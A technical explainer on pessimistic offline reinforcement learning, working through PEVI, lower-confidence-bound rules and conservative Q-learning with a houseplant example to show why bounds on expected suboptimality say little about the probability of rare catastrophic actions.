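# Suboptimality bounds in pessimistic offline reinforcement learning and the probability of catastrophic actions

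## What offline reinforcement learning is, and what counts as a catastrophic action

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns how to act from a fixed set of past records, such as a hospital's treatment histories or the logs of human drivers. The algorithm never tries an action during training, and its choices take effect in the real world only afterwards. Many of the methods with theoretical guarantees are pessimistic, meaning that they assign low values to whatever the records cover poorly. These guarantees bound how far the learned behaviour falls short of good behaviour on average across many runs, so they can still allow a rare disaster. How likely a disaster can be under such a bound depends on exactly what the theorem averages and on what counts as a disaster.

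### States, actions and expected return

The usual model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each step, an agent (a person or program that makes decisions) takes an action in its current state, receives a reward and moves to a next state. The probabilities of the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) uses the episodic version, in which each episode lasts H steps, called the horizon, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, so it lies between 0 and H. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

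For example, an owner looks after a houseplant over a horizon of ten days. Each morning the soil is dry or damp, and the owner either waters the plant or leaves it alone. A day that begins with a living plant earns a reward of 1, and a day that begins with a dead one earns 0. A dead plant never recovers. Watering dry soil is safe and makes it damp, and damp soil left alone is dry by the next morning. Watering damp soil has a 1 per cent chance of rotting the roots, which kills the plant overnight. Leaving dry soil unwatered is even riskier. The best policy is to water only when the soil is dry, and its return is always 10.

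Two quantities do most of the work in the theory. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state to the end of the episode under a given policy. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s now and follows the policy afterwards. A simple recursion, the Bellman equation, links them:

Q(s, a) = expected reward now + expected value of the next state.

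Suppose the soil is damp on the first morning. Leaving the plant alone and then acting optimally gives an expected return of 10. Watering it and then acting optimally gives 1 + 0.99 × 9 = 9.91. The difference, 0.09, is the action gap, which is the expected return lost by taking one action in one state, given optimal behaviour afterwards.

The corresponding measure for a whole policy is the suboptimality gap, ε, which is the expected return of a comparator policy, often the optimal one, minus the expected return of the learned policy. The theorems of pessimistic offline reinforcement learning bound this gap.

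### Learning from records alone

Researchers developed much of reinforcement learning on simulators, where an algorithm can try millions of actions and a bad one hurts nobody. Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that this approach fails when the environment includes patients, students or customers. Nobody has an accurate simulator of them, and an algorithm that experiments on real people will make its worst choices early, when it knows least. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) write in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that clinicians would hesitate to use even a fully trained policy, and that using a partly trained one is out of the question. A medical algorithm may therefore have only past treatment records to learn from.

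The algorithm gets a dataset of transitions, each listing a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. The policy, or mix of policies, that produced the dataset is called the behaviour policy. To do better than the behaviour policy, the learned policy has to act differently, which leads to states and actions that are rare in the dataset. This mismatch is called distribution shift.

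Distributional shift can cause harm even under very favourable conditions. Levine and colleagues consider a policy that learns by imitation from data in which every recorded state is labelled with the correct action. If the policy errs at a rate e on states like the recorded ones, the best possible bound on its expected mistakes per episode grows as H²e, up to a constant, where H is the horizon. This is because one mistake can lead to states the data doesn't cover, where the policy may keep making mistakes until the episode ends. If the policy could also collect labels in the states it reaches itself, the bound would grow only as He. With a horizon of 100 and an error rate of 0.001, the two bounds are 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes per episode, ignoring constants.

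The estimates are also noisy. An average over four records is an unreliable estimate of an action's value, and the highest of several such averages tends to be too high, because it is partly good luck. This is called the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) derive it in *Valuing Winners* for two treatments in a randomized experiment. The maximum is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality the expected value of the larger estimate is at least as high as the larger true mean, even when each estimate is unbiased.

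The size of the effect depends on how many records each action has. Suppose ten actions have identical true means and each recorded reward carries standard Gaussian noise. With one record per action, the action with the highest estimate looks, on average, about 1.54 units better than it is. With a hundred records per action, the excess shrinks to 0.15. If nine of the actions have a hundred records each and the tenth has only one, a rule that takes the highest average will pick the tenth more than 40 per cent of the time, only because its estimate is the noisiest. Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation, because the chosen policy and the estimation error both depend on the same data.

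When the actions have identical true means, overestimating one of them causes no loss. Berman and colleagues distinguish the inflated estimate from the regret, which is the true loss from picking the wrong action. Regret arises when the action with few records is in fact worse, which cannot be detected from a few lucky records.

These errors compound over many steps. Algorithms that rely on the Bellman equation compute each action's value from the estimated value of the next one, so an inflated estimate late in an episode also inflates the estimates for earlier steps. An agent that acts while it learns would try the overrated action, see a poor result and revise the estimate, but an offline algorithm cannot try it. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained a standard deep-learning algorithm offline on Hopper, a simulated hopping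 robot. They used three datasets: a million steps from an agent that acted with a lot of random variation, the running experience of a second agent that was learning at the same time, and a million steps from a trained expert. The offline agent did worse than the agent that had gathered the data in all three cases, even the second, where both agents used the same algorithm and learned from identical data. In the third, the offline agent soon began choosing actions the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged.

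More data of the same kind does not reliably fix this problem. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment on another simulated robot in which the return rose early in training and then fell sharply. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall.

### Pessimism on three actions

Pessimistic methods rank actions by deliberately low estimates of their value. Suppose a garden centre has tried three plant foods and scored each plant's health a month later on a scale from 0 to 1. The only decision is which food to use.

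| Plant food | Records | Average score | Penalty | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| B | 100 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| C | 4 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.13 |

The penalty comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how much the average of bounded measurements differs from the true mean. For N records, the penalty is √(ln 120 / (2N)). The 120 is chosen so that, with probability at least 95 per cent, all three true means lie within their penalties of the averages. A greedy rule picks food C based on four plants, but the pessimistic rule picks food A, which has the highest lower confidence bound (LCB).

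Jiang and Xie give a short explanation of why this works. When the bounds hold, the chosen action's true mean is at least its LCB, which is at least the best action's LCB because the rule chose the highest. So the loss is at most the best action's true mean minus its LCB, which is no more than twice its penalty. If food B were the best, the loss could not exceed 0.31. This limit depends only on how well the records cover the best action, so poorly recorded alternatives do not affect it. The theorems for full decision processes extend this idea to many steps.

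The penalty, however, measures how few records an action has, not how dangerous it is. Suppose food A kills one plant in a thousand. There is about a two-in-three chance that 400 records would contain no deaths. A single death would lower the average score by at most 0.0025, far less than a penalty of 0.08. Pessimism keeps the learner away from food C because hardly anyone has tried it, but it gives almost no protection against a rare hazard in an action that has been tried often.

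### Two kinds of catastrophic action

The word "catastrophe" covers two rather different things in this literature, and they leave very different marks on expected return.

In one sense, a catastrophic action is one that is certain to destroy most of the return still to come. We call such an action ruinous. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses "catastrophic" roughly this way, for errors that ruin the entire attempt at once. For example, a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. For the houseplant, pouring boiling water over it on the first morning would be ruinous. The owner collects 1 for that day and nothing more, so the action gap is 9 out of a possible 10.

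In the other sense, a catastrophic action is risky: it has a small chance of causing an irreversible event but is otherwise harmless. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines the payoff at each step as the probability of getting through that step without irreparable harm. Watering damp soil is risky. Its action gap is the probability of the event times the resulting loss, 0.01 × 9 = 0.09. That is a hundredth of the kettle's gap, even though the loss is the same if root rot kills the plant on the first night.

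The action gap also depends on timing. Pouring the kettle over the plant on the tenth morning has an action gap of zero, because the owner has already earned that day's reward and the episode ends before the next. The designer could choose a reward that penalises a dead plant at the end, so whether a catastrophe affects the return depends partly on how the reward is written. But as long as rewards stay between 0 and 1, no disaster can reduce an episode's return by more than H, though the people affected may consider the harm greater.

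### From one episode to many

Let the catastrophe probability p be the probability that one episode, run by a fixed policy, contains a catastrophic action or event. The definition must specify whether p counts actions or events, because the two probabilities can differ. For example, a policy that waters damp soil exactly once in every episode takes a risky action with probability 1 but kills the plant with probability 0.01.

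A deployed policy runs for many episodes. If they are independent and the policy stays the same, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n episodes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one catastrophic action is about 10 per cent after a hundred episodes, 63 per cent after a thousand and over 99 per cent after five thousand. To keep the chance below 5 per cent over ten thousand episodes, which many systems would complete quickly, p has to be below about one in 195,000.

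The steps need not be independent. Plaut, Zhu and Russell note that the chain rule of probability lets one multiply the chances of surviving each step, provided each is conditional on no earlier catastrophe. They also show that catastrophe can be nearly certain in the long run even when the average risk per episode tends to zero. If a learner's chance of catastrophe in episode t is 1/(t + 1), its average risk tends to zero, but so does its chance of surviving n episodes, which is ½ × ⅔ × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1). A policy that stops learning after offline training is worse off, because its p does not fall at all.

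The field aims at averages partly because expectations are convenient. They add up over steps, which is what makes the Bellman equation work, and they can be estimated well from samples. Habit also plays a part, since nearly all of learning theory, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell observe, assumes that no single mistake is too harmful. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Steier (2025), argues that clinical trials and vehicles need a firmer guarantee than average regret, namely that with probability at least 1 − δ the learned policy is within ε of optimal. This guards against an unlucky dataset, but "within ε" still refers to expected return, which is an average over episodes.

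AI safety research also uses pessimism, but it starts from the disaster to be avoided. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an untried action may lead to high reward forever or to low reward forever, and an agent that can learn only by trying cannot tell which. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that plans for the worst of its plausible world-models and sometimes defers to a mentor. The paper's safety theorem bounds the probability that this agent causes an unprecedented event. The offline theorems also rely on pessimism, but they bound the suboptimality ε instead of that probability.

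Policies with the same suboptimality gap ε can have different probabilities p of a catastrophe. Suppose the horizon is 10 and the gap is 0.1. One policy loses 0.1 in every episode and never does anything worse, so its p is zero. Another matches the optimal policy in 99 episodes out of 100 and loses everything in the remaining one, so its p is 0.01 and it has a 95 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe in 300 episodes. Both policies satisfy a guarantee that ε ≤ 0.1. What would have to be true of the environment, the reward or the data for such a guarantee to be informative about p?

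## Theorems on expected return: lower confidence bounds

How much we can learn about p from a bound on the gap depends on how the bound is derived, so this section follows one proof from start to finish. The garden centre's rule, which picks the action with the highest lower confidence bound, handles a single decision. Jin and colleagues extend it to episodes of H steps with the algorithm pessimistic value iteration (PEVI).

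### Pessimistic value iteration, step by step

PEVI starts at the end of the episode, because the value of an action on day 9 depends on what day 10 is worth. It sets V̂ₕ for h = H + 1, the value after the last step, to zero (a hat marks an estimate). Then, for h = H, H − 1, …, 1, it goes through four operations:

1. It estimates the Bellman backup of every state and action, which is the expected reward now plus the expected value of the next state according to V̂ₕ₊₁. Where states are few, the estimate is a plain average over the recorded visits. Call the estimate B̂ₕ(s, a) and the true expectation Bₕ(s, a).
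2. It subtracts a penalty Γₕ(s, a), which is larger where records are scarcer.
3. It truncates the result to the range from 0 to H − h + 1. With H − h + 1 steps left, each worth at most 1, no true value lies outside that range. This gives Q̂ₕ(s, a).
4. In each state it picks the action with the highest Q̂ₕ and passes that value back to the previous step as V̂ₕ(s).

Algorithms that learn by trial and error often add a bonus to rarely tried actions to encourage exploration. PEVI subtracts the same quantity as a penalty. Truncation can leave several actions with little data tied at zero, and the choice among them is then arbitrary.

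Suppose the houseplant's soil is damp on the ninth morning of ten, and the owner has 400 records of watering at this point, in which four plants died overnight, and 100 records of leaving the plant alone, in which none did. The tenth day is worth 1 if the plant is alive and 0 if it is dead, so the estimated backups are 1.99 for watering and 2 for leaving it alone. Three states (dry, damp, dead), two actions and ten days make 60 averages. For the bounds on all 60 to hold at once with probability 95 per cent, Hoeffding's inequality gives penalties of about 0.10 for the 400 records and 0.20 for the 100. The penalised values are therefore 1.89 for watering and 1.80 for leaving the plant alone.

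So PEVI waters the damp soil, even though four of the recorded plants died after this was done and none died under the alternative. The choice is reasonable by PEVI's own criterion, because four deaths in 400 lower the average return by only 0.01, while the alternative has fewer records and so receives a penalty that is 0.10 larger. Here pessimism steers the learner towards a rare hazard in a familiar action, rather than merely failing to protect against it.

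### When the penalties are large enough

Jin and colleagues call Γ an uncertainty quantifier with confidence parameter δ (they write ξ) if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the dataset,

|B̂ₕ(s, a) − Bₕ(s, a)| ≤ Γₕ(s, a) for every s, a and h at once.

The parameter δ accounts only for the chance of an unlucky dataset. The theorem assumes only that, given a state and an action, the recorded reward and next state follow the environment's true probabilities. Whoever collected the data may have chosen the actions in any way, even adversarially, so the data may not cover anything useful. Poor coverage loosens the bound rather than increasing δ.

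### Three sources of suboptimality

The proof follows one error through the episode. Let

ιₕ(s, a) = Bₕ(s, a) − Q̂ₕ(s, a),

the amount by which PEVI's value for an action falls short of a correct one-step calculation from its own next-step values. A positive ι means that PEVI has been too gloomy about that step, and a negative one that it has been too hopeful.

First follow the learned policy π̂. At each step, V̂ₕ equals the expected reward, plus the expected V̂ₕ₊₁ of the next state, minus ιₕ. Substituting the same expression for V̂ₕ₊₁, and so on to the end of the episode, turns the rewards into the true expected return of π̂ and leaves the errors over:

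V̂₁ = return of π̂ − Σ E_π̂[ιₕ].

Here E_π̂ is an average over the states and actions that π̂ meets, and the sum runs over all H steps. Now follow the comparator π*, the optimal policy, through the same estimates. It sometimes takes an action that PEVI did not rank highest, which adds a correction:

V̂₁ = return of π* − Σ E_π*[ιₕ] + Σ E_π*[Q̂ₕ(s, π̂(s)) − Q̂ₕ(s, π*(s))].

Both right-hand sides equal V̂₁. Setting them equal and rearranging gives the suboptimality gap as a sum of three terms:

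gap = − Σ E_π̂[ιₕ] + Σ E_π*[ιₕ] + Σ E_π*[Q̂ₕ(s, π*(s)) − Q̂ₕ(s, π̂(s))].

Jin and colleagues call the three terms, in order, spurious correlation, intrinsic uncertainty and optimisation error. The decomposition is exact and holds for any offline algorithm that builds its values this way, pessimistic or not.

Spurious correlation is the winner's curse accumulated over an episode. If the policy and the errors were independent, and the errors averaged zero over datasets, this term would also average zero. Intrinsic uncertainty involves the same errors, but along the path of the optimal policy. The environment determines that path, so it does not shift towards actions whose values the data happen to overestimate. Optimisation error is never positive for an algorithm that takes the action with the highest Q̂ₕ.

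What remains is to show that ι lies between 0 and 2Γ whenever the penalties hold.

The lower limit has two cases. If truncation raised Q̂ₕ to zero, then ιₕ = Bₕ, which is nonnegative because rewards are nonnegative. Otherwise, Q̂ₕ ≤ B̂ₕ − Γₕ ≤ Bₕ. For the upper limit, B̂ₕ − Γₕ ≤ Bₕ ≤ H − h + 1, so the cap at H − h + 1 has no effect. Hence Q̂ₕ ≥ B̂ₕ − Γₕ ≥ Bₕ − 2Γₕ.

With ι at least zero, the spurious-correlation term is at most zero and drops out. With ι at most 2Γ, the intrinsic uncertainty is at most twice the expected sum of the penalties. So, with probability at least 1 − δ and from every starting state,

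gap ≤ 2 Σ E_π*[Γₕ(s, a)].

The bound can be very loose. On the ninth morning, the bound on PEVI's loss is 0.39, but its actual loss is 0.01. If each day's records come from different plants and include 400 examples of the best policy's action, the bound over all ten days is about 8.9 out of a possible 10, which is almost no guarantee. Reducing it to 0.1 would require about 3.2 million records for each day.

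Tables of averages only work when there are few states, so for larger problems Jin and colleagues assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features of the state and action. The penalty is then larger for actions whose features point in directions that are rare in the recorded data. If K recorded episodes cover the optimal policy's features well enough, the gap shrinks in proportion to d^(3/2) H² / √K, up to a logarithmic factor.

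They also prove that no algorithm can improve on their linear bound by more than factors of d and H and a logarithm. In the environments used for that proof, the first action leads either to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, or to a bad state, which gives none, and the agent can't leave either state. The gap is therefore H − 1 times the extra probability of getting stuck in the bad state. Here a bound on return also bounds the chance of an irreversible outcome, because return depends only on which state the agent enters. But it bounds only the excess over the comparator's chance, and in these environments even the optimal policy gets stuck at least a quarter of the time.

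### Coverage of a single policy

PEVI's bound depends on the particular dataset. To predict in advance how much data a problem needs, theorists summarise coverage in one number. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define it for processes that run on indefinitely, in which a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ as much as a reward now, for some γ below 1. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) then plays the part of the horizon. Let d*(s, a) be the share of its discounted time that the optimal policy spends in state s taking action a, and μ(s, a) the share of the records with that state and action. Then

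C* = the largest value of d*(s, a) / μ(s, a) over all states and actions.

If the data come from the optimal policy, C* is 1. If an action takes up 20 per cent of the optimal policy's time but only 5 per cent of the records, C* is at least 4. If the optimal policy ever visits a state-action pair that is missing from the data, C* is infinite. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that such pairs can be left out of the ratio and accounted for separately, which loosens the bound by an amount that depends on how much time the optimal policy spends on them.

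Earlier theorems required the corresponding ratio to be small for every policy, a far more demanding condition. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree-shaped process, where each sequence of actions leads to a different leaf. With two actions and ten steps there are 1,024 leaves, so the worst ratio is at least 1,024 however one collects the data.

Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse the LCB rule in problems of increasing difficulty. A bandit is a single decision with one state, like the choice among three plant foods. A contextual bandit has S states but only one decision, like choosing a food for each of S species. For full decision processes, they use the VI-LCB algorithm, which sweeps repeatedly over the states, using a fresh batch of data each time. It keeps its old value and action for a state unless the new value is higher. The table gives the expected gap with N records, leaving out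 constants and logarithms. These figures are averages over datasets as well as episodes.

| Problem | Upper bound for the LCB rule | Lower bound for any algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, C* at least 2 | √(C*/N) | √(C*/N) |
| Contextual bandit, S at least 2 | √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N | √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N |
| Decision process, any C* | √(SC*/((1 − γ)⁵N)) | √(S(C* − 1)/((1 − γ)³N)) + S/((1 − γ)²N) |
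| Decision process, C* within about 1/N of 1 | S/((1 − γ)⁴N) | as in the row above |

Bandits are an unusual case. A greedy rule can do badly even on nearly perfect data. For any N of at least 500, there is a bandit in which the best action appears in over 90 per cent of the records and the greedy rule loses close to 0.3 on average. The LCB rule avoids this failure. But if the best action makes up more than half the records, copying the most common action is even better, with a loss that shrinks exponentially in N. If it makes up less than half, copying can fail completely. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of the LCB rule's penalty is optimal in both situations.

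With two or more contexts, the comparison reverses, and the LCB rule does better than copying the most common action. Copying can leave a loss of at least C* − 1 that more records do not remove, because the few bad records may all fall in the same contexts. The LCB rule matches the lower bound for every C*. When the records come almost entirely from an expert, its loss falls as 1/N instead of 1/√N. With 10,000 records, these rates are 0.0001 and 0.01, before the other factors.

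The S/N term comes from contexts in which the right action never appears in the data. A context that occurs once in N cases has about a 37 per cent chance of being absent from N records. The algorithm then has no data on that context and may take any action there, but the bound still holds because the context contributes so little to the average. Over a deployment of a million cases, though, a context that occurs once in 10,000 will come up about a hundred times. If a wrong action there is disastrous, even the fast rate for near-expert data allows many disasters.

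For full decision processes, the upper and lower bounds in the table do not quite match. Rashidinejad and colleagues conjecture that VI-LCB has the best possible dependence on C* over the whole range of C*, and they confirm this for a variant on a three-step example. A general proof is difficult because errors in later value estimates can change the choice at earlier steps, so having many records of the right action no longer ensures that the algorithm picks it.

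### How much data a given gap requires

Later work removed most of the excess dependence on the horizon. *Policy Finetuning* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) returns to episodes of fixed length H and defines C* as the largest of the values computed at each step. It first shows that a version of VI-LCB reaches a gap of ε with about H⁵SC*/ε² episodes. Two changes then reduce this to about H³SC*/ε², which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

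The first change makes the penalty depend on how variable the next state's value is, as well as on the number of records. An action that almost always leads to equally good states then receives a much smaller penalty. The earlier proof also needed separate data for each of the H steps, which left little data for any one step. The second change is to compute a rough value function first and use the divided data only to estimate a small correction to it.

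This rate held only for very small ε. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) puts the threshold at 1/H^2.5, which is about 0.003 for a ten-step problem. Reaching it takes around H⁹SC* samples, so for H = 10 the theorem becomes sharp only after billions of samples. Li and colleagues remove the threshold with a fairly simple algorithm that estimates a model of the environment from the records, then runs pessimistic value iteration on it with a variance-based penalty. The algorithm needs about H⁴SC*/ε² samples for any ε up to H. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the same result as H³SC*/ε² episodes, since each episode supplies H samples.

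The houseplant example has ten days and three states. With C* = 2 and a target gap of 0.1, the formula gives 600,000 episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The H⁵ rate gives 60 million. Under either rate, reducing the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 takes a hundred times as much data.

These minimax rates describe the hardest environment with the given H, S and C*. Much less data can suffice when the best action beats the others by a clear margin. But for small state spaces, it is essentially settled how fast the gap in expected return can shrink in the worst case. Any stronger protection against catastrophes therefore requires bounding something else or assuming more.

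### What the bound leaves open

Every quantity on the right-hand side of PEVI's bound concerns the comparator, which is the optimal policy. The penalties are measured along its path, and C* compares the data with it. The learned policy's path appears in only one of the three terms of the suboptimality decomposition, and pessimism keeps that term from increasing the suboptimality.

Jiang and Xie show that the usual analysis of a non-pessimistic algorithm requires the data to cover the learned policy as well. Since nobody knows in advance which policy the algorithm will learn, the data must cover all of them. Pessimistic theorems are useful because they avoid this requirement, but that is also why they provide so little information about where the learned policy goes. No theorem in this section limits the density ratio between the learned policy and the data, so the policy may enter states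 that are absent from the data, provided that its expected return remains high enough.

The comparator can also be dangerous. Suppose that watering damp soil makes the leaves lusher, which the owner values at an extra 0.1 each time, and that watered soil stays damp. The bonus then always exceeds the expected loss from root rot, so the optimal policy waters damp soil every morning. If the soil is damp on the first day, this policy kills nearly 9 per cent of plants by the tenth. A learned policy with a gap of zero can do the same. More data would not help, because with unlimited records the penalties vanish and PEVI maximises plain expected return.

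The term that the proof discards does contain something useful. Since ι is never negative when the penalties hold, the first of the two equations for V̂₁ implies

V̂₁ ≤ return of π̂.

PEVI's estimate V̂₁ is therefore a lower bound on the expected return of its learned policy. The same argument applies from any state at any step, so the estimates are lower bounds everywhere, including in states that the comparator never visits. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove the corresponding result for VI-LCB. In practice, the lower bound is more informative than the suboptimality bound, because the algorithm computes V̂₁, whereas the suboptimality bound involves an average over the trajectories of an unknown optimal policy.

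A lower bound on expected return at every state comes close to a safety guarantee against actions that are certain to be ruinous. If V̂ is 9 out of a possible 10 in some state, the learned policy cannot be about to take an action there that is certain to lose everything. But the bound does not rule out actions with a small risk of ruin. On the ninth morning, V̂ for damp soil is 1.89 and the true expected return from watering is 1.99, so the bound holds even though one plant in a hundred dies. PEVI's first operation, the Bellman backup, averages the values of good and bad next states into one number. PEVI subtracts the penalty afterwards, so the penalty only accounts for error in estimating that average.

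### Larger state spaces

When a state is an image or a patient's full history, hardly any state occurs twice in the data, and counting visits is useless. Jiang and Xie's survey describes how the theory copes. The learner begins with a class F of candidate Q-functions and a class Π of policies. For each policy, it keeps the candidates that roughly satisfy the Bellman equation on the data, and finds the lowest expected return that any of them implies. It then chooses the policy for which this lowest figure is highest. With probability at least 1 − δ, its gap to any covered comparator in Π is at most a constant times

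(V_max / (1 − γ)) × √(C ln(|F||Π|/δ) / n),

where V_max is the largest possible return, n is the number of records, C measures how well the data cover the comparator, and |F| and |Π| are the sizes of the two classes.

This requires a stronger assumption about F, which must contain the true Q-function of every policy in Π. F must also be complete for the comparator, meaning that applying the comparator's Bellman backup to any function in F gives another function in F. Completeness is hard to drop because one standard method of estimating Q-functions can diverge without it, even with unlimited data and a one-parameter class that contains the true Q-function. Enlarging F does not reliably make it complete, because the backup of each added function must also be in F.

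The left-hand side is still a difference between two expected returns. In some respects the guarantee is even more of an average than PEVI's, because PEVI gives a lower bound at every state, while here the bound applies only to the expected return from the usual starting states, and the function that attains it may be too optimistic elsewhere. The coverage requirement is also weaker. With linear features, C can be finite even if the comparator visits states and actions that never occur in the data, as long as their features resemble recorded ones. Under the weakest definition in the survey, the data need to cover only the comparator's average feature vector, which a rare and dangerous state barely changes.

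Searching through every policy in Π is rarely feasible, so Jiang and Xie also describe a more practical algorithm, PSPI, which improves its policy over K rounds. It outputs a mixture of all K policies, which draws one at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. The mixture's expected return is the average of the K policies' expected returns, so the theorem bounds only their average gap. A single policy can therefore have a gap as large as K times the bound. For example, with K = 100 and returns between 0 and 10, a bound of 0.1 allows 99 optimal policies and one with a return of 0, which the mixture would follow in one of every hundred episodes on average.

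## Theorems on expected return: conservative Q-learning

PEVI needs an explicit penalty for every state and action, which is hard to compute in large state spaces. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) instead builds the pessimism into the training objective, with fewer than 20 extra lines of code. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) became one of the most widely used baselines in the field. Its main guarantee is weaker than PEVI's in a way that matters for dangerous actions, because it covers only the average of a policy's action values in a state, not the value of each action.

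### Two training objectives

A standard offline algorithm fits its Q-function by minimising the squared Bellman error on the recorded transitions. This is the squared difference between Q(s, a) and a target, which is the recorded reward plus the discounted estimate of the next state's value.To counter overestimation, CQL's first objective adds a term that pushes values down:

α × (average Q under μ) + ½ × (squared Bellman error).

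Here μ is a distribution over actions, which can be the learned policy π itself, and α sets the strength of the push. With a separate table entry for every state and action, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target − α μ(a|s) / π_β(a|s),

where π_β is the behaviour policy, estimated from the records. The Bellman error counts an action in proportion to its share of the records, so it resists the push least where records are rare, and those values fall furthest.

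If α is large enough to outweigh the sampling error, repeating this update yields a pointwise lower bound (Theorem 3.1). With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated Q-value of every action in every recorded state is no higher than the true Q-value.

This is more pessimism than an algorithm needs if it only uses the policy's average value. The second objective therefore also pushes values up on the recorded actions:

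α × (average Q under μ − average Q under π_β) + ½ × (squared Bellman error).

The solution becomes

Q(s, a) = target − α (μ(a|s) / π_β(a|s) − 1).

Theorem 3.2 sets μ equal to π. With probability at least 1 − δ, and again for large enough α, the average of the estimates under π in every recorded state is no higher than the policy's true value there, although the estimate for a single action can be too high. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) draws the same distinction between the two kinds of bound. Kumar and colleagues also prove that the upward push has to use π_β, because with any other distribution the estimated value of some policy can be too high.

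### A common action and a rare one

In an example with a single decision between two actions and no sampling error, the behaviour policy takes the actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the learned policy takes each with probability 0.5.

| | Common action | Rare action |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Learned policy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ratio, learned to behaviour | 0.56 | 5 |
| Error in the estimate | +0.44α | −4α |

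The average error under the learned policy is 0.5(0.44α) − 0.5(4α) = −1.78α. So the policy's estimated value is too low, as Theorem 3.2 requires, even though the common action's estimated value is too high.

Now suppose the common action is the hazardous one. On the ninth morning in the houseplant example, watering damp soil is worth 1.99 and leaving the plant alone is worth 2, if we take the tenth day's values as known. The owner in the records watered on 90 per cent of such mornings. With α = 0.1, CQL's estimates for the half-and-half policy are about 2.03 for watering and 1.60 for leaving the plant alone. The policy's estimated value is therefore 1.82, which is below its true value of 1.995. But CQL wrongly ranks watering above leaving the plant alone, and its estimate for watering exceeds the highest possible return over two days. The next policy update will therefore favour watering.

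Theorem 3.4 gives the general form of this effect, which is called gap-expanding. If α is large enough, CQL overstates how good the recorded mix of actions is relative to the mix under μ. In the example, the recorded mix is 0.004 worse than the half-and-half policy but appears 0.17 better. This is useful when the alternative is an untested action that a network has overrated, but it also favors keeping any bad habit in the records.

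PEVI also chose to water, but only because the safe action had fewer records. With enough data, it would stop watering. CQL's correction depends on proportions, so at a fixed α it is the same for ten records as for ten million. Kumar and colleagues note that the α needed for a lower bound shrinks as data accumulate, and describe a variant that divides the correction by the number of records.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with a different kind of pessimism. The dataset covers only one of two slot-machine arms, and that arm pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the learner always pulls that arm, even if the other one is better. The paper's alternative learner briefly tries the unknown arm after deployment. That works well for slot machines, but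 not when a single try could be ruinous.

### Where the policy settles

The estimates change as the policy changes, so one update doesn't show where CQL ends up. Theorem 3.5 does. It concerns the empirical model, a decision process in which the recorded frequencies are the true probabilities. The policy with the highest CQL value is the one that maximises

return in the empirical model − (α / (1 − γ)) × average of D_CQL(s),

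where the average runs over the states that the policy visits in that model, and

D_CQL(s) = Σ π(a|s) (π(a|s) / π_β(a|s) − 1), summed over the actions.

D_CQL is the quantity that equalled 1.78 in the two-action example. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2021) identifies it as the Pearson χ² divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero only when the learned policy matches the behaviour policy, and grows fastest when the learned policy favours rarely recorded actions.

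For the damp soil, the optimum has a simple form. The learned policy waters with probability

0.9 − 0.00045/α,

or never, if this is negative. With α = 0.1 it waters on 89.6 per cent of damp mornings, and with α = 0.01 on 85.5 per cent. It stops watering altogether only if α is 0.0005 or less. Unlimited data would not change these figures.

The 0.00045 is proportional to the action gap, which is 0.01 here. In this example, CQL completely drops any common action whose gap is at least 20α. With α = 0.1, it would drop a common action as ruinous as the boiling kettle, which has a gap of 9. So CQL can drop a common action that is certain to be disastrous, but it largely keeps one that is only occasionally disastrous, because the expected loss is too small to justify departing from the records.

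### What "safe policy improvement" means

Theorem 3.6 compares the learned policy with the behaviour policy instead of the optimal one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

return of the learned policy ≥ return of the behaviour policy − ζ.

Kumar and colleagues call this a ζ-safe policy improvement. The allowance ζ is a sampling-error term minus the improvement that the learned policy achieves in the empirical model:

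ζ = 2 (C_r / (1 − γ) + γ R_max C_T / (1 − γ)²) × average of √(|A| (D_CQL(s) + 1) / |D(s)|) − improvement in the empirical model.

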